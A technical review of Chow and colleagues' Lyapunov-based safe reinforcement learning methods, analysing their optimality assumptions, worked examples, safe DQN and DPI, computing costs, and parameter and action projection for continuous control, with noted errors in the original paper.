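For safe value iteration, Chow and colleagues claim feasibility and convergence but not monotonic improvement. Since Q_k is not the true cost of any policy, a step that appears to lower the cost may raise it. Their convergence proof shows that the influence of the initial guess fades as runs end. That is enough for convergence in ordinary value iteration, which applies the same operator every time. In safe value iteration, the set of permitted actions changes with each new Lyapunov function, so the estimates converge only if the Lyapunov functions do.

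### When an optimal policy is permitted

Chow and colleagues base their analysis of both algorithms' optimality on their Lemma 1. As the previous section explained, this lemma shows that some auxiliary cost ε makes L_ε equal to the constraint value of an optimal policy π*. Because π* is unknown, they replace ε with the bound ε*(x) = 2·T̄·D_max·D_TV(x) and ask when π* is still allowed under L_ε*.

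The larger auxiliary cost could break the budget. It accrues at most T̄ times in a run, so it is enough that T̄ times its largest value stays within d0 − D_πB(x0). It could also bar π* indirectly, just as slack at B made the condition at A stricter. The surplus ε*(x) − ε(x) has to cover the extra surplus that π* meets at the next state compared with the baseline. Assumption 1 rules out both problems:

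max_x ε*(x) ≤ D_max · min{ (d0 − D_πB(x0)) / (T̄·D_max), (T̄·D_max − D̄) / (T̄·D_max + D̄) },

where D̄ is the highest constraint value that any policy has from any state. Theorem 1 states that, under this assumption, L_ε* is a Lyapunov function for the baseline and permits an optimal policy.

Theorem 2 turns this into a way to compute the optimum. At each state, a "safe" Bellman operator minimizes immediate task cost plus expected future cost over the action probabilities that L_ε* permits. Applied repeatedly, this operator converges to a unique function V*, and by the theorem V*(x0) is the optimal cost of the constrained problem. The policy that attains the minimum at each state is permitted and therefore feasible, so its cost V*(x0) can't be below the optimum. But π* is also permitted, so the minimum at each state is no worse than what π* achieves, and V*(x0) can't be above the optimum.

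In the grid-world that Chow and colleagues use for their experiments, the baseline must be very close to an optimal policy to meet this condition. There, T̄ is 200 steps, D_max is 1 and d0 is 5. Even if the baseline never hits an obstacle, the first term of the minimum is only 5/200 = 0.025. Since ε*(x) is 400 times the total variation distance between the baseline and an optimal policy, that distance can be at most 0.025/400 = 0.0000625 at every state. Where the optimal policy always takes the same action, the baseline may take a different one at most once in 16,000 visits on average.

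The other term can only reduce the permitted distance, and it probably does. A policy that moves back and forth between two neighbouring obstacles would be on an obstacle in about 192 of 200 steps at the experiment's noise level, which lowers the permitted distance to roughly 0.00005.

The problem goes beyond small numbers. The ideal ε(x) is a difference between two averages of D_π*, and D_π* lies between 0 and T̄·D_max, so the ideal ε(x) is at most T̄·D_max·D_TV(x), which is half of ε*(x). Summed over a run, the constraint cost of the optimal policy π* then exceeds the baseline's by at most half the gap between the baseline's cost and the limit. So if the baseline's cost is below the limit, the cost of π* is too.

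But an optimal policy π* that stays strictly below the limit is also optimal without any limit. If another policy had a lower expected cost, the agent could follow it in a small fraction of runs and π* in the rest. This would lower the expected cost while keeping the constraint value below d0, which contradicts the optimality of π*. (A stationary policy can reproduce the mixture by matching its visit frequencies.) Assumption 1 therefore holds only if the baseline is already optimal or the limit makes no difference to the optimal cost. In the second case, the optimal cost in Theorem 2 can also be computed by solving an ordinary decision process without the limit.

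For the delivery robot, a better baseline than the corridor therefore does not help. If the baseline takes the canteen with probability p below one half, its distance from the coin toss is 0.5 − p and the permitted distance is (0.5 − p)/288. The actual distance is 288 times the permitted one for every such p.

Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify, because it requires an estimate of the distance to an unknown policy. They still use Theorem 1 to justify repeating the update, arguing that the permitted set will contain an optimal policy once the baseline is close enough. The theorem doesn't support this argument for problems in which the limit matters. It also concerns L_ε*, while the algorithms use an auxiliary cost that is either computed by the linear program or set to a constant. In the same passage, Chow and colleagues concede that the algorithms "do not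 have optimality guarantees", though they often return a near-optimal policy in practice.

The paper's appendix bounds how far the final policy can be from the optimum, but it treats costs as rewards, so its improvement terms are zero for an algorithm that lowers costs. With the signs corrected, the gap is at most the first policy's cost minus the guaranteed improvements. This bound compares the final policy's cost with zero instead of the optimal cost. In the grid-world, where every route takes at least 24 moves, the bound would be at least 24 even for an optimal policy.

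### Two wings of a building

A small example shows how the repeated algorithm can settle on the wrong policy. A robot starts at a lift that takes it to the east wing or the west wing with equal probability. In either wing it can use a quiet route or take a shortcut through a crowded hall, where it bumps into one person. The shortcut saves one minute in the east and five in the west, and the limit is half a bump per run on average. The best policy is to take the shortcut only in the west, which uses the whole limit.

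Suppose the first baseline never takes a shortcut and ε is constant. The budget is 0.5 and a run lasts two steps, so ε is 0.25 and the hall needs an allowance of 1.25. The condition then permits the shortcut with probability at most 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 in each wing. Because the shortcut saves time in both wings, step 3 uses the full 0.2 in each. The next two rounds raise the probability to 0.32 and then 0.392 in both wings. The probability approaches 0.5, which uses up the limit.

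| Policy | Shortcut, east | Shortcut, west | Expected bumps | Minutes saved per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe policy iteration from the cautious baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Safe policy iteration from "east only" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Optimum | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Every policy the algorithm produces is feasible and improves on the previous one, but the final policy saves only 60% as much as the optimal policy. If the baseline already takes the shortcut in the east and never in the west, no budget is left, so the algorithm returns the baseline unchanged.

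The algorithm fails to reach the optimum partly because its improvement is monotonic. It never makes a policy slower from any state, but the robot would have to become slower in the east to reach the optimum. A different initial ε would have helped. If it had put all the slack on the west wing, the first update from the cautious baseline would have permitted the optimum. But choosing ε this way requires knowing where slack improves the policy most.

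This is a general difficulty with dynamic programming under a limit on the total. Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the run has reached. A robot that starts in the east wing with a limit of half a bump should take the shortcut half the time, but the optimal policy from the lift never takes the shortcut in the east wing. The right choice in the east wing depends on what the robot could gain in the west wing, even though it is not there. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an even smaller example, with two states and deterministic transitions, in which no policy is optimal from every starting state. For this reason, *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) uses the linear program instead of backward induction.

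Chow and colleagues describe Theorem 2 as, to their knowledge, the first result to connect optimality in a CMDP with Bellman's principle. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) had already addressed that connection. It considers a 1996 counterexample by Haviv and preserves a form of the principle by changing the constraint at later states to account for the slack the agent has used before reaching them. In *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, Chang (2023) still finds no established optimality equation for the usual formulation, which depends on the starting state.

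Other iterative methods had met the same obstacle. The method in *A policy improvement method in constrained stochastic dynamic programming* (Chang, 2006) improves a base policy at all states, as safe policy iteration does, and reaches a locally optimal policy. The algorithm in *An exact iterative search algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes* (Chang, 2014) reaches an optimal policy through a sequence of improving feasible ones, but may need as many iterations as there are policies. A 25 × 25 grid with four moves has about 10^376 deterministic policies. Satija and colleagues prove that their backward-value method improves monotonically, but acknowledge that its final policy may be suboptimal and do not establish by how much.

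Updating the policy as a whole avoids the problem. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) adds a small multiple η of the logarithm of the unused part of the limit to the objective. The logarithm falls without bound as the policy approaches the limit, so small enough steps stay inside it, and the policies the method converges to are approximately optimal. In the two-wing example with η = 0.1, the resulting policy takes the shortcut in the west 96% of the time and never in the east. The logarithm penalizes a bump equally in both wings, so the method gives up bumps in the east to allow more in the west. The hard part is choosing steps small enough to stay within the limit but large enough to make progress.

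### The planning experiment

The two-wing example is deliberately unfavourable, but safe policy iteration did well in the planning experiment by Chow and colleagues. A vehicle crosses a 25 × 25 grid from one corner to a randomly placed goal on the opposite edge. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal earns 1,000, and each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost, which has a limit of 5. One move in twenty goes to a random neighbouring cell. The obstacle density ranges from 0 to 0.5, and each result is an average over 20 trials.

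The comparison includes the step-wise and super-martingale surrogates, each with value iteration and policy iteration, as well as the Lagrangian method and the linear program. All methods are given the transition probabilities and start from the policy with the lowest constraint cost.

| Method | Within the limit? | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | At every density | Consistently good |
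| Safe value iteration | At every density | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse as density grows |
| Four surrogate algorithms | Yes | Close to the cautious starting policy |
| Lagrangian method | Not at higher densities | Near-optimal in most settings |

The proof guarantees that both Lyapunov methods stay feasible in this setting, so their feasibility in the experiments is more a check of the implementation than a test of the theory. The performance results are more informative because no theorem predicts them. Starting from the same cautious policy, the Lyapunov methods improved much more than the surrogate methods did. Chow and colleagues do not report whether these runs used the linear program's auxiliary cost or the constant one, and the two can permit very different policies.

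The paper attributes the decline of safe value iteration to numerical instability, without further analysis. The lack of monotonic improvement may also contribute. With more obstacles, the good routes become longer and more winding, so the cost estimates take more rounds to become accurate. Meanwhile, the algorithm builds its Lyapunov functions from policies based on poor estimates. The paper also attributes the Lagrangian method's violations to numerical problems, but there the result is an unsafe policy instead of a slow one.

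### Computing time

The case for these algorithms over the linear program rests on computing time, since for a known finite problem the linear program already gives the exact optimum. In each round, the safe algorithms solve |X′| small programs with |A| unknowns and |A| + 2 constraints. Including the evaluation of the policies, Chow and colleagues estimate the work for K rounds as

O( K·|X′|·|A|³ + K·|X′|²·|A|² ),

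compared with O(|X′|³·|A|³) for the linear program. They put K in the worst case at the order of T̄ for safe value iteration and |X′||A|·T̄·log T̄ for safe policy iteration, and say that K is much smaller than |X′||A| in practice. The worst-case figures come from work on ordinary dynamic programming, where the permitted actions don't change from round to round. They can't be exact here, as the A–B example never finishes.

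For a larger test they used a 60 × 60 grid, which has 3,600 cells and 14,400 state-action pairs.

| Method | Rounds | Time per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | 60 | about 25 s | about 1,500 s |
| Safe value iteration | about 200 | about 25 s | about 5,000 s |
| Linear program | – | – | over 9,500 s |

The total for each safe algorithm is the product of its two reported figures, and the 25 seconds may cover only the policy update. Safe policy iteration was about six times as fast as the linear program, and safe value iteration was about twice as fast. Based on the operation counts, the expected speedups would be factors of 240 and 72.

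Part of the difference probably comes from the software. Chow and colleagues solved 3,600 linear programs in 25 seconds, or about 7 milliseconds each, which is slow for a problem with four unknowns whose solution mixes at most two actions. Comparing the few possible pairs of actions directly would be much faster than calling a general solver, so the test is weak evidence of how large the advantage could become. The test also leaves out the Lagrangian method, which only requires solving an ordinary dynamic program for each value of the multiplier.

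For a known problem of this size, waiting two and a half hours for the exact optimum may be the better choice. The Lyapunov method is more useful when the linear program is too large or the agent must act while it learns, but those conditions also make it harder for the feasibility proof to hold.

### The premises of the feasibility proof

The proof that every policy meets the limit uses five premises. A finite, known problem can satisfy all of them.

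1. **Known transitions.** The Lyapunov condition averages L over the possible next states, and the budget for ε depends on how often the baseline visits each state. Both calculations use the true transition probabilities.
2. **Exact evaluation.** The algorithm computes the baseline's constraint value and the Lyapunov function without error. Strictly, the proof needs only a non-negative L that satisfies the condition for the new policy and has L(x0) ≤ d0, but exact evaluation is how the algorithm obtains one. The task cost need not be exact.
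3. **The condition at every state.** The new policy satisfies the Lyapunov condition wherever it can go, including states that the baseline rarely or never visits.
4. **A policy class that can represent the solution.** The agent executes exactly the action probabilities that the small linear programs return. In a table, it can set them at one state without changing them at any other.
5. **A feasible start.** The first policy meets the limit. If it doesn't, the budget is negative and no non-negative ε fits within it. If the transitions are unknown, somebody has to supply this policy, and *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) assumes that the agent knows both a strictly safe policy and its expected cost before learning begins.

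## Neural networks for large state spaces: safe DQN and safe DPI

Safe policy iteration solves a small linear program at every state, so it can't run when the state is a camera image or the transition probabilities are unknown. For such problems, Chow and colleagues propose safe DQN, based on safe value iteration, and safe DPI, based on safe policy iteration. Both follow the exact algorithm but replace each exact step with an estimate.

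| Exact step | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Solve linear equations for the baseline's values | Fit neural networks to sampled transitions |
| Choose ε from the visit frequencies | Compute one constant from two estimates at the start state |
| Solve the small linear program at every state | Solve it at a batch of sampled states |
| Store the resulting action probabilities in a table | Train a policy network to imitate them |

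### Three critics and one constant

Each algorithm trains three critics, networks that estimate a value for each state and action. Q̂ estimates the remaining task cost, Q̂_D the remaining constraint cost and Q̂_T the number of steps left in the run. Q̂_D and Q̂_T both estimate these values under the baseline policy π_k.

The time critic is there because of the auxiliary cost. If ε is the same at every state, the total ε that the baseline collects is ε times the number of steps it still takes. The Lyapunov function is therefore a sum of two quantities that a network can learn separately:

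Q̂_L(x,a) = Q̂_D(x,a) + ε′ · Q̂_T(x,a).

The constant ε′ is the unused part of the limit divided by the expected run length, with both estimated at the start:

ε′ = ( d0 − Σ_a π_k(a|x0)·Q̂_D(x0,a) ) / Σ_a π_k(a|x0)·Q̂_T(x0,a).

For example, if the baseline hits an average of three obstacles in a 40-step run and the limit is five, ε′ is (5 − 3)/40 = 0.05. Computing an auxiliary cost that varies by state would require the baseline's visit frequencies, which these critics don't provide.

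Substituting Q̂_L into the Lyapunov condition shows what the constant permits:

(π(·|x) − π_k(·|x)) · Q̂_D(x,·) ≤ ε′ · [ 1 − (π(·|x) − π_k(·|x)) · Q̂_T(x,·) ].

A choice that leaves the expected run length unchanged is allowed to add up to ε′ to the expected constraint cost. One that shortens the rest of the run by a step is allowed to add up to 2ε′, and one that lengthens it by a step isn't allowed to add any.

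None of this requires the transition probabilities, although one of the published NeurIPS reviews of Chow and colleagues' paper concludes that the agent must know the dynamics to update its policy. The definition of Q_L does contain those probabilities, and the pseudocode for the policy update had a broken reference where it should have named the problem to solve. But the full algorithms use the learned Q̂_L, which already averages over next states. The agent therefore needs samples instead of a model, but errors in the critics affect its policy updates.

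### Imitating the answers

The small linear program at each state keeps its form, but the critics' estimates replace the exact values. The agent solves it only at the sampled states, so it still needs a policy for all the others.

The agent could instead solve the program at each state it meets while acting. But the program at x uses the baseline's action probabilities at x, and those come from solving the previous round's program, which uses the baseline before that. After a hundred rounds, every decision would require solving a hundred programs with a hundred sets of saved critics. Chow and colleagues avoid this with *policy distillation*, in which a network π_φ learns to reproduce the solutions and then serves as the next baseline.

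The training loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's action probabilities p and the program's solution q, averaged over the sampled states. With m = (p + q)/2, it is

D_JS(p,q) = ½ Σ_a p(a)·log( p(a)/m(a) ) + ½ Σ_a q(a)·log( q(a)/m(a) ).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero if the two distributions agree and at most log 2, about 0.693. It also stays finite when q gives some actions zero probability, which is common because a solution needs to mix at most two actions.

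But a small loss doesn't imply that the network's policy satisfies the Lyapunov condition. In the A–B example, suppose the program returns the optimum, which chooses "short" with probability 0.5, and the network learns a probability of 0.55. The loss is about 0.00125, less than 0.2% of its maximum, but the constraint value is 0.32, above the limit of 0.3. A network that learned 0.45 would be safe but have the same loss, because the loss ignores the direction of the error.

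### One round of safe DQN

Safe DQN extends the deep Q-network (DQN), a widely used algorithm that stores past transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random batches of them. It repeats these steps:

1. Draw an action from the current policy π_k, execute it, and store the state, the action, both costs and the next state x′ in the buffer.
2. Draw a batch of transitions from the buffer.
3. Move Q̂_D(x,a) towards d(x) + Σ_a′ π_k(a′|x′)·Q̂_D(x′,a′), and Q̂_T(x,a) towards 1 + Σ_a′ π_k(a′|x′)·Q̂_T(x′,a′).
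4. Compute ε′ and Q̂_L, and solve the small linear program at each x′ in the batch. Call the solution π′.
5. Move Q̂(x,a) towards c(x,a) + Σ_a′ π′(a′|x′)·Q̂(x′,a′).
6. Train the policy network to imitate π′ at the states in the batch.
7. At longer intervals, refresh the older copies of the critics that supply the targets.

The transitions may come from earlier policies, because the targets in step 3 average over the actions that π_k would take at x′, whatever the agent did there at the time. (The printed update rule has a minus sign that would move the estimates away from their targets. Descending the squared error requires a plus.)

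Safe DPI differs mainly in step 5. Its task critic averages over the current policy π_k instead of π′, so Q̂ estimates the cost of the policy the agent is running. The algorithm solves the linear programs and distils the result only after fitting all three critics. With exact critics, exact distillation and every state in the batch, this would be safe policy iteration with a constant ε, including its guarantee that no round makes the policy slower. Safe DQN has the same weakness as safe value iteration, since its Q̂ need not be the true cost of any policy.

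Chow and colleagues also suggest a partial update for safe DPI, π_{k+1} = (1 − α)·π_k + α·π′, with α between 0 and 1. In the exact setting this keeps the policy feasible because the Lyapunov condition is linear in the action probabilities, so a mixture of two policies that satisfy it also satisfies it. With networks, a small α also limits how much a single bad update can change the policy.

### A price at every state

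Solving a linear program for every sampled state is slow. In the experiments, the agent trained on ten batches of 128 transitions after each episode and kept each baseline for 50 episodes. If it solves one program per transition, it solves 64,000 programs per baseline, about a hundred times as many as the exact algorithm needs for the same 625-cell grid. Each program took 7 milliseconds in the planning experiment, and at that speed 400 baselines would take about two days.

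As a faster alternative, Chow and colleagues add an entropy term with a small weight τ > 0, which gives the program a nearly closed solution. At a fixed state, the problem becomes

minimise Σ_a π(a)·[ Q(a) + τ·log π(a) ] subject to (π − π_B)·Q_L ≤ ε.

Put a price λ ≥ 0 on the constraint. The Lagrangian is then

Σ_a π(a)·[ Q(a) + λ·Q_L(a) + τ·log π(a) ] − λ·( π_B·Q_L + ε ).

Setting its derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero, while keeping the probabilities' sum at one, makes Q(a) + λQ_L(a) + τ log π(a) the same for every action. Therefore

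π_λ(a) ∝ exp( −( Q(a) + λ·Q_L(a) ) / τ ).

To find λ, substitute this policy back into the Lagrangian, which gives

g(λ) = −τ·log Σ_a exp( −( Q(a) + λ·Q_L(a) ) / τ ) − λ·( π_B·Q_L + ε ).

The best price maximises g. The derivative of the first term is the average of Q_L under π_λ, so at a maximum with λ > 0

π_λ·Q_L = π_B·Q_L + ε.

The new policy uses exactly the allowance available at that state. If the policy for λ = 0 already satisfies the condition, λ stays at zero and there is no equation to solve.

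The paper prints this optimality condition with a wrong sign: it sets the *sum* of π_λ·Q_L, π_B·Q_L and ε to zero. The exact Q_L is never negative, so that equation has no solution when ε is positive. The same error appears in the polynomial that the paper derives from it. With z = exp(−λ), the correct form is

Σ_a [ Q_L(a) − π_B·Q_L − ε ] · exp( −Q(a)/τ ) · z^(Q_L(a)/τ) = 0.

A binary search finds a suitable λ easily, because raising λ shifts probability towards actions with a lower Q_L. The derivative of π_λ·Q_L with respect to λ is −1/τ times the variance of Q_L under π_λ, so π_λ·Q_L never increases as λ rises. If ε is positive, a large enough λ always satisfies the condition, since the lowest Q_L can't exceed the baseline's average Q_L.

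In the first round of the A–B example, the constant ε is 0.182 and Q_L is 0.3 for "long" and 0.773 for "short". Suppose "short" saves one minute and τ is 0.1. Without the constraint, the policy would almost always take "short". The correct equation requires an average Q_L of 0.482. The penalty is then about 2.2 minutes per unit of allowance, and the policy takes "short" with probability 0.385, the same as in the linear program.

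Each state here has its own multiplier, which the algorithm computes before it changes the policy, whereas the Lagrangian method uses one multiplier for the whole problem. The entropy term also removes the tie that left the delivery robot's policy undetermined at λ = 3. Satija and colleagues use the same approximation for discrete actions in their backward-value method.

The appendix extends the formula to continuous actions by replacing Q and Q_L with quadratic approximations around an action μ, which turns π_λ into a Gaussian. Let g be the gradient of Q + λQ_L at μ and H its matrix of second derivatives, which must be positive definite. The mean of the Gaussian should be μ − H⁻¹g, but the printed formula has −μ in place of μ. When μ is already the best action (g = 0), the printed formula would therefore center the policy on −μ. The equation for λ also becomes an integral over actions that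 generally requires numerical approximation.

### Learning in the grid-world

Chow and colleagues test both algorithms on the 25 × 25 grid from the planning experiment, but do not give the agent the transition probabilities. Obstacles cover 30% of the grid in the normal setting, so a route of 24 to 48 moves that ignored them would cross about 7 to 14 obstacles. The limits are d0 = 5 and d0 = 1.

The agent observes either a "one-hot" list of 625 numbers, all zero except for a one at the agent's cell, or a colour image of the whole map, which it processes with a convolutional network. Combining these two observation types with two limits gives four tasks, each run for about 20,000 episodes. The comparison includes ordinary DQN and DPI without a limit, and Lagrangian versions of both whose multiplier comes from an extensive grid search.

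| Method | Task performance | Constraint cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Safe DQN and safe DPI | Good, in some cases similar to DQN and DPI | Within the limit once the agent has found a safe policy |
| Lagrangian DQN and DPI | Often worse, and sensitive to initial conditions | More prone to violations, notably with one-hot observations and d0 = 5 |

In a further test, the Lagrangian method learned its multiplier by gradient ascent and did no better. The results favour the Lyapunov algorithms, especially since a grid search over multipliers gives the Lagrangian method many extra training runs, some of them presumably unsafe.

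The return is a coarse measure of performance because, with a reward of 1,000 at the goal, a detour of 20 moves lowers it by only about 2%. Returns "similar" to those of unconstrained DQN therefore show that the agent reliably reaches the goal, but they give little information about how much the safety limit slows the agent down.

The experiment is also a weak test of scale. For one-hot observations, the critic has hidden layers of 16, 64 and 32 units and four outputs. This gives it about 13,000 weights, while the table it replaces would have 2,500 entries. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, so 20,000 episodes provide up to two million moves, or 800 for each state-action pair on average. If the map stays fixed during a run, as it must for an agent that sees only its own position, this would be enough to estimate the transition probabilities directly and apply the exact algorithm. The image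 task is harder because the network has to extract the position from the picture, but the underlying problem is no larger. One NeurIPS reviewer called the experiments "very small scale" and asked about standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

Satija and colleagues independently tested the Lyapunov method on a similar 12 × 12 grid, with 20 random seeds, and found that it kept to the limit less well than their own method. They used a different learning algorithm, n-step SARSA, so their result doesn't directly contradict the earlier ones. But it does show that keeping to the limit depends on more than the Lyapunov condition.

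### Starting from an unsafe policy

In the pseudocode, both algorithms take a feasible policy as input, but in the experiments Chow and colleagues start from a randomised policy "to make the tasks more challenging". An agent that wanders at random for 100 steps on a map with 30% obstacles spends roughly 30 of them on an obstacle, six times the looser limit and thirty times the stricter one. Consistent feasibility is proved by induction from a feasible initial policy, so the proof does not apply in that case, and the theory does not bound the harm done before the agent finds a safe policy.

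The formulas also behave differently when the baseline is unsafe. With 30 expected hits, a limit of 5 and runs of 100 steps, ε′ is (5 − 30)/100 = −0.25. The Lyapunov condition then requires the new policy to lower the average of Q̂_L by at least 0.25 at every state. Where all four moves have nearly the same Q̂_L, no policy can do that, so the linear program has no solution. The pseudocode does not specify how to handle this case. In the entropy version, λ would grow without bound and the policy would converge to the action with the lowest Q̂_L. But with a negative ε′, every additional step lowers Q̂_L by 0.25, so this policy may stay on empty cells instead of heading for the goal.

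The agents in the experiments nevertheless found safe policies, and Chow and colleagues report that all later policies "remain safe throughout training". This is encouraging because the exact theory predicts the same behaviour after a feasible start. With learned critics and distilled policies, however, the theorem does not guarantee it, so the evidence is limited to four small tasks. The results are also averages over 20 trials, which can hide a violation in a single trial. For example, if nineteen trials had 4 hits each and one had 20, the average would be 4.8, below the limit of 5.

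### What the authors claim for the theory

Chow and colleagues claim that safe DPI is safe during training if "both value and policy approximations" have "low error". They don't say how low the error must be, or whether it must be low on average or at every state, so an agent has no way to check whether the condition holds.

A second NeurIPS reviewer also asked for a clearer separation between the theory and the experiments, but for a different reason. The theory assumes a maximum run length for every stationary policy. Taken literally, this means that no state can occur twice in a run, but a vehicle on a grid can move back and forth between two cells. The final paper acknowledges that the assumption may seem restrictive and tries to justify it with a time-out. A time-out does limit the length of a run, but the value of a state then depends on the number of steps left, and neither observation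 includes a clock. The safety bound does not need this assumption, so errors in the critics and in the distilled policy are the more serious gap.

The follow-up paper, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019), describes the 2018 theorems as covering the case "when the CMDP is finite and known" and the evaluation of large or unknown problems as empirical. It claims that its own algorithms are safe throughout training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". *LC-SAC* (2026), a paper on Lyapunov-constrained learning for stabilisation and tracking, still lists reliance on function approximation among the recurring limitations of Lyapunov-based methods.

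## Continuous actions: projecting the parameters or the action

Safe DQN and safe DPI choose among a few separate actions, such as the four moves on a grid. A wheeled robot instead sets a forward speed and a turning rate, each of which can take any value within a range. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* extends the Lyapunov approach to such problems. *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2021) is a revision of that paper for a robotics conference.

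### Why the linear program no longer works

With continuous actions, the small linear program at each state has infinitely many unknowns, and the sum in the Lyapunov condition becomes an integral:

∫ ( π(a|x) − π_B(a|x) ) · Q_L(x,a) da ≤ ε(x) at every state x.

Q_L is now a neural network, so the integral usually has no closed form. The states are also continuous, so there are infinitely many such conditions. Dividing each action dimension into levels does not help much, because an action for the simulated four-legged "ant" in the experiments consists of eight numbers, and ten levels for each would give 100 million actions per state.

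Chow and colleagues therefore switch to *policy gradient* methods. A network with weights θ maps the state to an action, or to the mean of a Gaussian distribution over actions, and each update shifts θ slightly in a direction that lowers the expected task cost. They build on two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). PPO learns only from runs of the current policy and penalises large changes to it. DDPG also reuses old transitions from a replay buffer, so it usually needs fewer new ones.

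The costs are now discounted, so a cost t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much, with γ just below 1. A constant auxiliary cost ε then adds up to ε/(1 − γ) over a run, whatever the agent does, and the largest constant within the budget is

ε = (1 − γ) · ( d0 − D_πB(x0) ).

If γ is 0.99 and the baseline leaves 10 units of the limit unused, ε is 0.1. Discounting also makes the time critic unnecessary, because Q_L is the constraint critic Q_D plus a constant.

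### Parameter projection

Chow and colleagues propose two ways to make the condition manageable. Parameter projection, which they call θ-projection, treats it as a restriction on the weights. For a small change Δ = θ − θ_B, the left side of the condition at x is approximately Δ · b(x), where

b(x) = ∇_θ E_{a∼π_θ}[ Q_L(x,a) ], evaluated at θ_B.

The agent can estimate b(x) from sampled actions. But this still leaves one inequality, Δ · b(x) ≤ ε, for each of infinitely many states. One could impose only the strictest of them, but the maximum over states is not differentiable, and Chow and colleagues expect it to make training numerically unstable. They average over M sampled states instead:

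Δ · b̄ ≤ ε, with b̄ = (1/M) Σ_i b(x_i).

This is weaker than the original requirement, since slack at some states can hide a violation at others.

The update then minimises u·Δ + (β/2)·ΔᵀHΔ subject to this one inequality. Here u is the gradient of the task cost and the second term penalises changes in the policy's action probabilities. H contains the second derivatives of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

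Δ = −(1/β) · H⁻¹( u + λ·b̄ ), with λ = max{ 0, −( β·ε + b̄ᵀH⁻¹u ) / ( b̄ᵀH⁻¹b̄ ) }.

If the unconstrained step already satisfies the inequality, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is the price on constraint cost that makes the step use exactly the allowance. The algorithm computes this price afresh for every update. (In the pseudocode, the formula for the constraint gradient contains the task critic, where the constraint critic belongs.)

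### How averaging leads back to CPO

The averaged inequality was already known in another form. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, had proposed an algorithm for training neural network policies under the same kind of limit, usually abbreviated as CPO. The connection takes two steps. First, since Q_L and Q_D differ only by a constant, they have the same gradient with respect to θ. Substituting the value of ε therefore gives

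Δ · (1/M) Σ_i ∇_θ E_{a∼π_θ}[ Q_D(x_i,a) ] ≤ (1 − γ) · ( d0 − D_πB(x0) ).

Then one divides by 1 − γ and moves the baseline's constraint value to the left:

D_πB(x0) + (1/(1 − γ)) · Δ · (1/M) Σ_i ∇_θ E_{a∼π_θ}[ Q_D(x_i,a) ] ≤ d0.

CPO uses this constraint after linearisation. Chow and colleagues conclude that CPO without its line search belongs to their class of algorithms.

Averaging also removes most of the Lyapunov approach. If states are sampled as often as the baseline visits them, with later visits discounted, the second term is Δ times the gradient of the total constraint cost, by the policy gradient theorem. The inequality is then the original limit, D_π(x0) ≤ d0, with its left side replaced by a first-order approximation. The Lyapunov function had split this limit on the whole run into one condition per state, but averaging combines these conditions into one again, so the same update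 could have been derived without a Lyapunov function.

A first-order approximation can permit an unsafe policy even when every value is exact. In the A–B example, suppose a policy with a single weight θ chooses "short" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and the baseline has p = 0.1. The baseline's constraint value is 0.14, which is 0.16 below the limit of 0.3. The slope of the constraint value at the baseline is 0.4 · p · (1 − p) = 0.036, so the linear inequality permits θ to rise by 0.16/0.036 = 4.44. That increase gives p = 0.90 and a constraint value of 0.46, about 50% above the limit.

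CPO guards against such steps by checking the new policy against sampled estimates of the original, non-linearised constraint and shortening the step until the check succeeds. In this example, a search that halves the step each time would reject the full step, narrowly reject half of it (0.3025) and accept a quarter of it (0.20). Parameter projection omits this search and relies on the penalty β to keep steps short.

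The search does not make CPO safe either, because the estimates still use states that the old policy visits. Achiam and colleagues bound the resulting violation for an update that solves their optimisation problem exactly. If the average KL divergence between the two policies is at most δ, then

D_new(x0) ≤ d0 + √(2δ) · γ · A_max / (1 − γ)²,

where A_max is the largest change, at any state, in the expected constraint cost if the new policy chooses one action and the old policy takes over afterwards. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and A_max = 0.01, the bound allows the new policy to exceed the limit by 14. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that satisfies the limit exactly in theory, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use.

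### Action projection

Action projection, or a-projection, keeps a separate condition for each state. It applies the condition only when the agent reaches that state. The network proposes an action a_θ, and a final *safety layer* replaces it with the closest action that the Lyapunov function permits:

minimise ½‖a − a_θ‖² subject to Q_L(x,a) − Q_L(x,a_B) ≤ ε,

where a_B is the baseline's action at x. Dalal and colleagues had introduced such layers in 2018 for limits on a single step, and Chow and colleagues use the Lyapunov function to extend them to limits on a whole run.

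The layer acts at every state the agent reaches, as the safety proof requires, rather than only at a sampled batch of states, as in safe DPI.

The permitted actions can still form a complicated set, because Q_L is a neural network. Chow and colleagues therefore linearise Q_L around the baseline's action. With g = ∇_a Q_L(x,a) evaluated at a_B, the condition becomes

g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε,

which describes a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a line in two dimensions or of a plane in three. The 2021 version also adds a mixing weight η between 0 and 1 that draws the action towards the baseline. The layer then minimises

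½(1 − η)‖a − a_θ‖² + ½η‖a − a_B‖²

over that half-space.

The solution follows from the Lagrangian. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 on the condition, setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives

(1 − η)(a − a_θ) + η(a − a_B) + λg = 0,

and therefore

a = (1 − η)·a_θ + η·a_B − λg.

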